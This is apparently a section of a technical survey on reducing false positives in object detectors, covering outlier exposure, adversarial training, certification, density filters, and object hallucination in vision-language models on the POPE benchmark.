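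Training on noise images could also cause misses. If a detector learns that grain means "absent", it may miss a bird in a grainy photograph taken at night. Fan and Yezzi report that few photographs were mistaken for noise, but their test photographs had no added noise, so this result doesn't rule out the problem. Developers could guard against it by adding the same noise to photographs of birds and labelling those "present". Grain would then no longer predict the label, so the detector would have to rely on visible features of the bird.

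## Wider negative examples and models that answer "absent" by default

Training on one kind of noise often fails because the detector mostly learns to recognise that noise. Developers can instead train on much more varied negatives, or build a model that reports a bird only when an input resembles the birds it has seen. Researchers designed most of these methods to keep classifiers from giving confident answers to out-of-distribution inputs. Bird detection is a different problem, because an unfamiliar input can still contain a bird, but most of the methods work for it with small changes.

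### Training on unrelated photographs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, continued training ordinary classifiers on large collections of unrelated photographs, which they called outliers. They made no attempt to match the unfamiliar inputs that they would later use for testing. For a classifier that gives class $c$ the probability $f_c(x)$, with $k$ classes in all, the training minimises

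$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\Big],$$

where $x$ is a photograph with the label $y$ and $x'$ is an outlier. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, $1/k$. The researchers set $\lambda = 0.5$ for images. In use, the classifier rejects an input if its highest class probability is below a threshold.

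For a detector that gives a bird the probability $p(x)$, the matching second term is $-\log(1 - p(x'))$, the ordinary loss for an example labelled "absent". Outlier exposure then means adding a broad collection of photographs to the negatives. For their CIFAR networks, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. The developers of a bird detector would have to remove every image that contains a bird, or they would train the detector to miss birds.

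The table gives the share of familiar test images that a classifier wrongly rejects when its threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of unfamiliar inputs. This is equivalent to a detector's miss rate. Each figure is an average over eight or nine kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Classifier's training images | Before outlier exposure | After |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
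| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Unrelated photographs also helped the classifiers reject noise images. When the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 95% of Gaussian noise images, the share of familiar images it wrongly rejected fell from 14.4% to 0.7%. For noise in which every value is either −1 or 1, that share fell from 47.6% to 0.5%. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, it fell only from 51.7% to 49.0% on this two-valued noise. The researchers had also used uniform noise, among other inputs, to choose $\lambda$, so noise was not a completely new kind of input in these tests.

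#### Noise and generated images as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using noisy photographs as the outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar inputs. The retraining experiments described earlier failed in the same way.

Generated images did little better. The researchers tested an earlier method in which a second network learns to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this method raised the share of familiar images wrongly rejected from 32.3% to 37.3%. Continuing the training with real photographs lowered it to 11.8%.

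The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes found unfamiliar inputs with an average precision of 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and with 50 it was 85.3%. Using only 50,000 photographs from the web collection worked nearly as well as using far more. The outliers also did not have to resemble the test inputs. For example, the house-number classifier learned to reject emojis after exposure to photographs of natural scenes.

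But outlier exposure helped much less when unfamiliar inputs looked like familiar ones. To reject 95% of photographs from 69 new kinds of scene, the Places365 classifier had to reject 87.3% of familiar scenes before this training and 87.5% after it. A bird detector trained this way could still report birds in photographs of bats or paragliders. Giving the most difficult outliers more weight helped with the hardest cases but made detection of noise slightly worse. Models seem to learn different things from hard and easy negatives, so developers need both.

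Training with outliers hardly reduced accuracy on the original task. The CIFAR-10 error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27% when the researchers fine-tuned an already trained network with outliers, and fell to 4.26% when they used outliers from the start.

Their experiment closest to a presence detector used a CIFAR-10 network with a separate output for each class. Given a familiar and an unfamiliar image, it rated the unfamiliar one as stranger 88.8% of the time before outlier exposure and 97.1% after. An ordinary classifier did slightly better, at 97.8%. Adding a "reject" class to the classifier worked less well than lowering its confidence in all the existing classes.

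### Searching near each negative

Developers can also search during training for small changes to a negative that make the detector report a bird. Hein and colleagues first trained networks on plain noise images, a method they called CEDA, by adding the term

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{c}\log f_c(z)\Big]$$

to the ordinary loss, where $z$ is a noise image. This penalises the network's highest class probability on noise. In a second method, ACET, they penalised the worst image near each noise image instead:

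$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{|u_i - z_i| \leq \epsilon}\;\max_{c}\log f_c(u)\Big].$$

They allowed changes of up to $\epsilon = 0.3$ to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched for the worst image with 40 steps of PGD. For a bird detector, the inner loss would be $-\log(1 - p(u))$. Half of each training batch was noise, made the same way as in their tests on ordinary networks.

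The table shows the share of inputs that CIFAR-10 networks accepted when the confidence threshold was set so that 95% of the real test images passed. For the attacked noise, the researchers used 200 steps of PGD instead of 40.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Plain noise (CEDA) | Worst image near noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacked noise images | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
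| House numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |

Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that an attack on noise images could still work after a network had trained on noise, but they did not report how often. Here it worked 98.3% of the time, although the network accepted no unaltered noise images. ACET almost completely stopped this attack without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 photographs (8.44%, against 8.87% for the ordinary network). On digits, however, training on plain noise reduced acceptance of attacked noise to 0.2%, compared with 4.2% for ACET.

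Training on noise worked surprisingly well on house numbers but made no real difference on the other photographs, so noise is not a substitute for varied photographs among the negatives. ACET also did not change how the networks behave very far from the data. Hein and colleagues could still make the CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident by scaling up uniform noise, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

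#### Combining worst cases with photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, applied the same idea to photographs. They gave the classifier an extra class, "out-of-distribution", and used its probability as a strangeness score. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Draw 400,000 outliers at random from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Compute the strangeness score for each and sort them, with the least strange first.
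3. Skip a fixed share of the list and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train on these, replacing half of them with the worst image that PGD can find nearby.

For CIFAR-10 they skipped the first 50,000 outliers, and for CIFAR-100 the first 200,000. They chose these numbers by testing on separate images. The network scores the outliers at the top of the list as most like the known classes, and some of them may actually show an object from one of those classes. Starting too far down the list also gave worse results, because the remaining outliers were too easy. The method resembles how Rowley and colleagues collected false positives for their face detector, but it adds a search for worse versions of each one.

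The trained model rejects an input when the strangeness score reaches a threshold $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues set this threshold so that the model wrongly rejected 5% of familiar test images, then measured the false-positive rate

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Omega(x)} \mathbb{1}\{\text{the model accepts } x + \delta\}\Big],$$

where $x$ is an unfamiliar photograph and $\Omega(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. An input therefore counts as a false positive if any of the changes tried makes the model accept it. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. In the "corrupted" test, the researchers made 75 damaged versions of each image and used the one with the lowest strangeness score.

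| Method | Unaltered | Corrupted | Small attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 56.25% | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| ACET | 12.28% | 66.93% | 74.45% | 96.88% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% |

Outlier exposure worked very well on unaltered images but failed under attack. ACET's 74.45% is not directly comparable to the much better 0.8% in its original test, which started from noise images and used a different network.

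Both parts of ATOM were necessary. The false-positive rate under the small attack was 23.76 percentage points higher when outliers were chosen at random, and 79.35 points higher without the search for worse versions.

The results for CIFAR-100 were much weaker. ATOM still did fairly well against small attacks, with 38.72% false positives, but it accepted 93.15% of the corrupted images. Chen and colleagues' claim that ATOM generalises surprisingly well to attacks it had not trained on is true mainly for CIFAR-10.

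The tests also covered only attackers who want a false positive. The model rejects 5% of familiar images, but Chen and colleagues measured that rate on unaltered images and did not consider the worst possible change to each one. An attacker could cause a miss by slightly altering a photograph of a bird to push its strangeness score above the threshold, but the tests did not measure how often that would work.

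### Scores that fall away from the data

Radial-basis units already give a low score to inputs far from their centres, so noise images almost never set them off. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input has to be. Take a radial-basis classifier with $K$ classes, units of width parameter $\gamma$, and a constant $\alpha$ that measures how much the units' weights differ between classes. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ when the distance $r$ to the nearest centre satisfies

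$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}.$$

The required distance grows very slowly with the weights. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, raising $\alpha$ from 1,000 to a million increases it by only about a third.

Although these units reject distant inputs well, developers seldom build detectors from them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that they generalise poorly. Grezes adds that they do not extend easily to many layers and that their centres must be computed from the data before training. He suggests that this complexity may be why they never became popular.

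His own design, described earlier, avoids some of these problems by starting from an ordinary trained network. Each unit keeps its weights, and its output becomes

$$\varphi\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2\Big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the usual nonlinear function, $c$ is a centre and $\sigma$ is a width. To convert a network, Grezes places each centre at the point nearest the origin where the unit's weighted sum is zero, and then increases $\sigma$ until the network behaves as before on real data. The converted units still respond over a wide region, so further training is needed to narrow it. The design also worked well against one-step attacks on digits, but Grezes reports limitations on a harder task, recognising spoken commands under stronger attacks.

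#### Prototypes instead of features

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, changed how a network combines its evidence. Their digit network compares an image with 2,000 learned patterns, called memories, and passes the strength of each match through the function

$$F_n(x) = \begin{cases} x^n & \text{if } x \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

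When $n = 2$, doubling the strength of a match makes its value four times as large. When $n = 30$, the same doubling makes it about a billion times as large, so a few very good matches outweigh a great many weak ones. The memories tended to be features shared by several digits when $n$ was small, while most became prototypes of a single digit when $n$ was large. Test error stayed between 1.4% and 1.8% for all the values of $n$ tried.

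The researchers then started from noise images and changed the pixels step by step to make the network report a chosen digit. This produced speckled patterns that looked like nothing to people for $n = 2$ and $n = 3$, and recognisable digits for $n = 20$ and $n = 30$. An attacker who used this procedure against a similar bird detector would draw a bird, so "present" would be the right answer.

The network with $n = 30$ correctly classified about 97% of the digits altered to fool the networks with small $n$. But the evidence is limited to small, centred digits, and another search method might still find meaningless images that fool the network. Birds vary much more in shape and position, so a bird detector would probably need a great many prototypes to avoid missing them.

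#### A guarantee over a whole region

*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) introduces CCU, which builds a density model into the classifier. A density model estimates how likely an image is under some source. The class probabilities are provably close to uniform far from the training data, and this guarantee holds throughout a region instead of at single points. The paper reports no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images.

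A simplified version for a bird detector shows how such a guarantee works. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be a density model fitted to the training images, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ a much broader one, and $q(x)$ the output of an ordinary network, between 0 and 1. Define the probability of a bird as

$$p(x) = q(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

However confident the network is, $p(x)$ cannot exceed the fraction on the right. Suppose the images have 784 pixels and both densities are Gaussian with the same centre, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At a distance $r$ from the centre,

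$$\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = 784\log 2 - \frac{3}{8}r^2.$$

This reaches zero at a distance of about 38 from the centre. At 39, the probability of a bird is already below one in 100 billion. If an input is 45 from the centre, every image within 6 of it is at least 39 from the centre, so none of them can trigger the detector.

But the guarantee gives no protection at shorter distances. Noise with $s = 1$ around the same centre is typically at a distance of 28, where the fraction is almost exactly 1, so only the network $q$ can reject it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, CCU accepted only 3.39% of unaltered unfamiliar photographs, but 99.91% after a small attack. The proof still holds, because the attacked photographs need not lie in the region it covers. A photograph without the bird can be very close to the training data, and most false positives on real photographs will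 be that close.

### Thresholds set from birds alone

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about misses instead. Hechtlinger and colleagues estimated a separate density $\hat p(x \mid y)$ for each class $y$ and returned every class whose density passed its own threshold:

$$C(x) = \{y : \hat p(x \mid y) \geq \hat t_y\}.$$

This set can contain several classes or none. If the only class is "bird", the rule is a bird detector, and an empty set means "absent".

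They used $\hat p(x \mid y)$ because an ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the image. If an image has a density of $10^{-50}$ under one class and $10^{-60}$ under another, and the classes are equally common, the classifier will be almost certain of the first. Comparing each density with a fixed threshold would rule out both classes.

To set the threshold, the developers hold back some birds from the density model. Suppose they hold back 999 and choose the 50th lowest density among them as the threshold. If a new bird comes from the same source, its density is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it falls below the threshold with a probability of 5%. The general guarantee is

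$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where the developers choose $\alpha$. It holds even for a poor density model, but only as an average over new images from the same source. It puts no limit at all on false positives, and it may fail if the camera or the season changes.

In the earlier noise test, Hechtlinger and colleagues used densities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, each computed from 2,048 features of a trained network. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the most permissive setting they used for this test, all 100 noise images got an empty set, meaning that none of the 1,000 detectors fired on any of them. With only 100 images tested, the true share of noise images that would set off at least one detector could still be about 3%.

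Ordinary photographs were much harder. With half of the correct labels included ($\alpha = 0.5$), a photograph got 2.7 labels on average, and 25.2% of photographs got none. Only 0.5 of those 2.7 labels were correct, so fewer than one in five reported objects was present. The 1,000 detectors missed half of their objects and still fired on about 0.2% of the photographs without them. A lower $\alpha$ would reduce the misses but produce more false positives. Rejecting every noise image therefore doesn't show that a detector will be precise on photographs.

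The researchers also attacked 200 photographs. The table gives the share of attacked images for which the set contained the original class and the class the attack produced. The thresholds were intended to include 75% of correct labels.

| Attack | Original class reported | Attacker's class reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, any wrong class | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| One-step attack, any wrong class | 75.0% | 72.0% |
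| L-BFGS, chosen class | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| PGD, chosen class | 43.0% | 25.5% |

Attacks towards any wrong class usually left both the right class and a wrong one in the set. This helps a classifier's users see that the answer is uncertain. For detectors, it means that the right one still fires and a wrong one also fires about 70% of the time. Attacks towards a chosen class caused far fewer false positives but many misses. The attacks seem to have targeted the network's ordinary classification rather than the density thresholds, so attacks on the thresholds might cause more errors.

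### Certificates for a given input

A test under attack shows only that certain searches failed. A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. For a linear detector the proof takes one line, because the worst change of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel raises the score to exactly

$$f(x) + \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 784 weights of equal size and $\|w\| = 1$, their absolute values sum to 28. If a chair photograph scores −5 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, no permitted change can raise its score above −2.2, so the detector will always answer "absent".

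For a deep network, developers can use interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer after another. The resulting upper bound on the score is never lower than the true worst score, but it may be far higher. For example, if a later unit subtracts two values that are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1, although the difference is always 0. Developers therefore have to train the network to keep the bounds tight, which can reduce accuracy.

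GOOD, a method from Hein's research group, trains a classifier to keep this upper bound on confidence low around outliers. ProoD, a later method from the same group, combines an ordinary classifier with a separate, certified model that judges only whether an input is familiar. Both certificates cover only small, bounded changes to a particular out-of-distribution input. Because they limit confidence only on unfamiliar inputs, they don't protect against an attacker who wants to hide a bird.

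#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify both answers, and it works with any detector. The developers add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, run the detector on each and answer "present" if it fires on at least half. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the detector fires on a share $p$ of the copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, this share can rise to at most

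$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{d}{s}\right).$$

An answer of "absent" therefore cannot change as long as

$$d < -s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The right-hand side also appears in the earlier bound on distances to false positives, which showed that at least half of the noisy samples have a false positive within that distance for an ordinary detector. The smoothed detector gives the same answer for every image within that distance of the original. If the detector reports the object in more than half of the copies, then by the same argument the smoothed answer stays "present" under any change shorter than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

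Developers have to estimate $p$ from samples. With $s = 0.1$ and no detections in 10,000 copies, the earlier calculation gives a guaranteed distance of about 0.34, with 95% confidence. A change of that length, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by less than a quarter of a brightness level.

Stronger noise gives longer distances, but the detector then has to recognise birds through that noise and may miss small or faint ones. For a model that draws boxes, the developers can apply the method to the highest bird score among all the boxes. The certificate then covers whether the model reports a bird, but not where.

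Smoothing also guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. If the detector reports a bird in a noise image and in nearly all noisy copies of it, smoothing will certify the false positive. When the object is absent, a certificate is useful only if the detector answers "absent", and an attacker who may submit any image can look for one where it doesn't.

### Filtering out strange inputs first

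Developers could leave the detector unchanged and put a filter in front of it that rejects unusual inputs. The obvious choice is a density model, which learns how likely different images are. A model trained on photographs should give noise images a very low likelihood, so the filter would reject them.

However, such models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar photographs than to familiar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on CIFAR-10. In pairs of one CIFAR-10 photograph and one photograph of a house number, the model gave the house number the lower likelihood only 15.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To reject 95% of the house numbers, the filter would also have to reject 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and others had reported similar failures, which is one reason Hein and colleagues decided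 against using a density model for ACET.

The results on noise were just as uneven. The filter separated Gaussian noise from photographs perfectly, but to catch 95% of noise with only two possible values, it had to reject 61.4% of the photographs. Testing the filter only on Gaussian noise would have missed this failure.

Outlier exposure improved the filter. For each pair of a familiar image and an outlier, Hendrycks and colleagues used the loss

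$$\max\{0,\; m + \ell(x_{\text{in}}) - \ell(x_{\text{out}})\},$$

where $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood and $m$ is the number of pixels. The loss is zero only when the model rates the outlier as less likely by a wide margin. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 15.8% to 75.8% for house numbers, but only from 44.2% to 56.5% for two-valued noise. Catching 95% of the house numbers would still have meant rejecting 86.9% of the familiar photographs.

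An image can have a high density without being typical. Samples of the Gaussian noise described earlier lie in a thin shell around a plain grey image, where the density is highest. For images with 3,072 values, the grey image has about $e^{1536}$ times the density of a typical sample, even though random sampling will never produce it. A filter that rejects only low densities would accept the grey image. Something similar may happen with smooth photographs, such as those of house numbers, though this example does not prove it.

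Even a perfect filter would cause misses, because some strange images contain birds. Sehwag and colleagues showed that real filters are also vulnerable to attack.

### Alarms for altered images

Other filters look for signs that someone has altered an image, which researchers often call detecting adversarial examples. These filters detect attacks rather than objects. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images is closely related to classifying them correctly, though many people had expected detection to be easier.

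Take a model that gives each image a label or raises an alarm. It is robust on an original image $x$ up to a distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or raises the alarm. Tramèr uses it to build a model that never raises an alarm. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, the new model works as follows:

1. Run the original model on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
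2. If it raises the alarm, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that does not, and return its label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This new model is robust up to a distance of $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $\hat x$. The original image $x$ is within the search area and does not raise the alarm, so the search always finds an image. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The original model is robust up to that distance, so the label must be right.

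Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a model with an alarm that is robust up to $\epsilon$. The model raises the alarm whenever some image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input gets a different label from the input.

The theorem works for any set of labels, including "present" and "absent". If a bird detector with an alarm resists changes of length 2, there is also a detector without an alarm that resists changes of length 1. The second detector is far too slow to run on real images because of the search in step 2, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers currently seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, though he accepts that this is not settled. If unlimited computation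 at the time of use could make classifiers much more robust, a strong alarm would be less surprising.

#### Checking published claims

The theorem gives a quick way to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published defences and found that 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. For example, one CIFAR-10 defence was claimed to handle 75% of images correctly under changes of length up to 2.9. This implies a classifier that is right on 75% of images under changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier was right on only 30%. A defence for digits was claimed to resist changes longer than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, which are large enough for an attacker to turn one digit into another.

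Most of these defences had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the alarm, and other researchers later broke many of them with attacks designed to avoid it. Certified defences do not have this problem, and their results agree closely with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier correctly classified 39% of images when each pixel value could change by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, while a certified model with an alarm reached 37% for changes of up to 8.

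The same check applies to new claims. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that robustness to small changes remained largely unsolved for classifiers, so a claim of a nearly perfect detector is more likely to reflect weak testing than a major breakthrough.

The theorem covers only altered versions of images that the model would normally receive. It does not cover patches on objects, because the usual way of measuring a patch's size does not give a proper distance between images. It also does not cover noise images, because they are not slightly altered photographs, so a filter that only has to reject noise could be much easier to build.

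## Models that are asked about an object by name

Many newer models take an object's name as input along with the image, so the same model can look for a bird in one photograph and a fire hydrant in the next. Some are vision-language models, which connect a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of vectors called image tokens. Users can ask them "Is there a bird in the image?" Others are open-vocabulary detectors, which take a short phrase and return boxes or outlines around the matching objects, or nothing if they find none.

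A vision-language model also has a score. If $x$ is the image and $q$ the question, it is

$$\Delta(x,q) = \log p(\text{yes} \mid x, q) - \log p(\text{no} \mid x, q).$$

A user who takes the more likely answer is using a threshold of 0. For these models, the absent class consists of image-name pairs. A photograph of a sparrow is in this class when the question is about a fire hydrant, so developers can create a new negative example by changing the name instead of the image.

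### How expectations lead to "yes"

Some objects usually appear together, so the rest of a scene gives information about whether an object is present. Let $r$ be the part of the image where the object would be and $c$ the rest of the scene. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{present}\mid r,c)}{P(\text{absent}\mid r,c)} = \log\frac{P(r\mid \text{present},c)}{P(r\mid \text{absent},c)} + \log\frac{P(\text{present}\mid c)}{P(\text{absent}\mid c)}.$$

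If nine in ten photographs of dining tables include a chair, the last term is $\log 9$. The right answer is then "absent" only if the pixels in $r$ are more than nine times as likely without a chair as with one. A clear view of an empty floor easily meets that standard. The last term is a base rate, so using it is correct. The false positives arise when a model gives the pixels too little weight, or when its training data overrepresents the object.

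Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found signs of such expectations when they had vision-language models describe photographs from MSCOCO, a collection labelled with 80 kinds of object. In four of the models, roughly half of the objects wrongly mentioned belonged to the ten most common kinds. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the wrongly mentioned objects belonged to the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables. The models' training data came largely from MSCOCO, which would explain the pattern, though the researchers did not test this by retraining a model on different data.

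Models may also get some of their expectations from text. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, report that language models learn a lot about the visual world before they process any images. Developers therefore need relatively few images to adapt them to visual tasks. But a model that has learned from text that tables come with chairs may expect a chair beside a table that has none.

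### The POPE test

Li and colleagues turned the problem into a yes-or-no test called POPE. They took 500 MSCOCO photographs and asked six questions about each, three about objects in the photograph and three about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

- **Random:** any objects that the photograph lacks.
- **Popular:** the most common objects in the collection that the photograph lacks.
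- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear with those in the photograph but are missing from it.

The questions in the adversarial setting depend only on how often objects appear together, so every model gets the same ones. Despite the setting's name, nobody alters the photographs or searches for questions that a particular model gets wrong. The result is therefore an average error rate on harder questions, not a worst-case rate.

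Since half of the questions are about absent objects, the false-positive rate is $2Y - h$, where $Y$ is the share of "yes" answers and $h$ the hit rate. The table gives the rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | False positives, random | False positives, popular | False positives, adversarial | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% | 6–7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 17–18% |
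| LLaVA | 90.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% | under 1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 92.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% | under 1% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

InstructBLIP's false-positive rate nearly tripled when the questions named more plausible objects, while its miss rate barely changed. The last three models answered "yes" to almost every question, so they were nearly useless as detectors.

Li and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, as their main measure. It can be misleading here, because a program that always answers "yes" scores 66.7. They asked LLaVA the question in four wordings and took its steady scores, between 66.67 and 68.65, as evidence that POPE is stable. But a model that answers "yes" almost every time would be expected to get similar scores however the question is worded.

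These models are old, but researchers still use the test. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version with 27,000 questions about photographs from three collections.

### Removing the object from the picture

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested how much newer models depend on the picture. They first deleted image tokens at random. With 75% gone, the POPE accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models showed no steady decline and did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing.

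This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The encoder mixes information between parts of the image before the deletion, so the remaining tokens may still describe the whole scene. A model may also need only a few tokens to recognise a bird. Every model's accuracy fell to near 50% when it was given no image, so the models do use the image.

Editing the object itself gives better evidence. The researchers took questions whose right answer was "yes" and blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or replaced the object with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

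| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

A blacked-out object leaves a silhouette, and a person might well recognise a bird from its outline. Replacing the object is the clearest test, because the right answer is then "no" unless the photograph contains another object of the same kind. The models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time after replacement.

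The score $\Delta$ fell after each kind of edit but usually stayed well above its level without an image, a level that indicated little preference for either answer. In these models, then, the surrounding scene contributes a great deal to the false positives, and the question alone does not seem to produce most of them.

### Noise, blank images and missing images

No published test seems to measure how often vision-language models from 2025 or 2026 report objects in pure noise. Lan and colleagues came closest, by mixing each photograph $I$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

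$$\tilde I = (1-\alpha) I + \alpha\epsilon.$$

The strongest reported setting for one of the tests was $\alpha = 0.75$, which leaves the photograph with a quarter of its contrast, so the result is a noisy photograph rather than pure noise. In another test, large parts of photographs were blacked out. Most models stayed well above 50% accuracy under both kinds of damage.

In another test, the researchers let the models answer "unknown". With $\alpha = 0.75$, Qwen3-32B chose this option 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. Molmo-7B chose it 16% of the time, and the other four models chose it at most 3% of the time. When the models were given no image, "unknown" was the only justified answer, but InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time and the other six never did.

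A model's accuracy without an image is not enough to determine its false-positive rate. In a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, a model scores 50% whether it always answers "yes", always answers "no" or guesses. Anyone testing on noise or blank images should therefore count the "yes" answers for each object separately.

#### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Some models even describe details of an image they never received. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) credits Asadi and colleagues with the term "mirage" for such answers. The researchers compared models' answers with and without images on four sets of medical and other expert questions, including some about presence, such as whether a scan shows signs of pneumonia. They left one model, GLM-4.6-flash, out of their main results because, on three of the four sets, it gave too few usable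 examples of admitting that it lacked an image.

Mirages may have two causes. A model may infer the answer from the wording of the question, or it may build an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist and answer from that. Removing questions whose wording gives away the answer from the training data would help only with the first.

To look for traces of mirages inside the models, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations when an image was present. On radiology questions, a linear classifier recognised mirage-like answers from Qwen3-32B 72% of the time. Classifying the difference between two matched examples is easier, and a classifier did this correctly 96% of the time.

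The labels are only indirect, however. The researchers called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, but a model could have used the image properly and still reached the same answer without it. They present the two causes as a hypothesis and leave a causal test to future work.

### Whether the image encoder registers absence

*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false positives come from the image encoder or the language model. It took POPE questions with random objects that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, and used the model's image encoder to measure how well each picture matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". The encoder alone was right about 83% of these questions, so the paper concluded that the errors come mainly from the language model.

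Always giving the same answer would have scored almost as well as the encoder's 83.01% accuracy. Together with a precision of 83.71% and a hit rate of 98.33%, that accuracy implies that about 82% of the questions had the same right answer. On the remaining questions, the encoder was wrong about 85% of the time. If "present" was the positive class, as is usual for POPE, those were the questions about absent objects. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the encoder registers absence.

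A second experiment supports the conclusion somewhat better. Ren and colleagues compared the model's output probabilities when it was given an image with those of its language model when it was given only text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so wrong answers were closer to what the text alone would produce. But an unclear image that gave the model little information could also have this effect.

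Their remedy subtracts some of the text's influence. For a yes-or-no answer, let $m$ be the score $\Delta$ with the image and $u$ the score from the text alone. The corrected score is

$$m + \alpha(m - u).$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, the score from the text alone is $u = 2$, and adding the image lowers it to $m = 0.5$. The corrected score is $-1$, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". On POPE, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by up to 6.45 percentage points.

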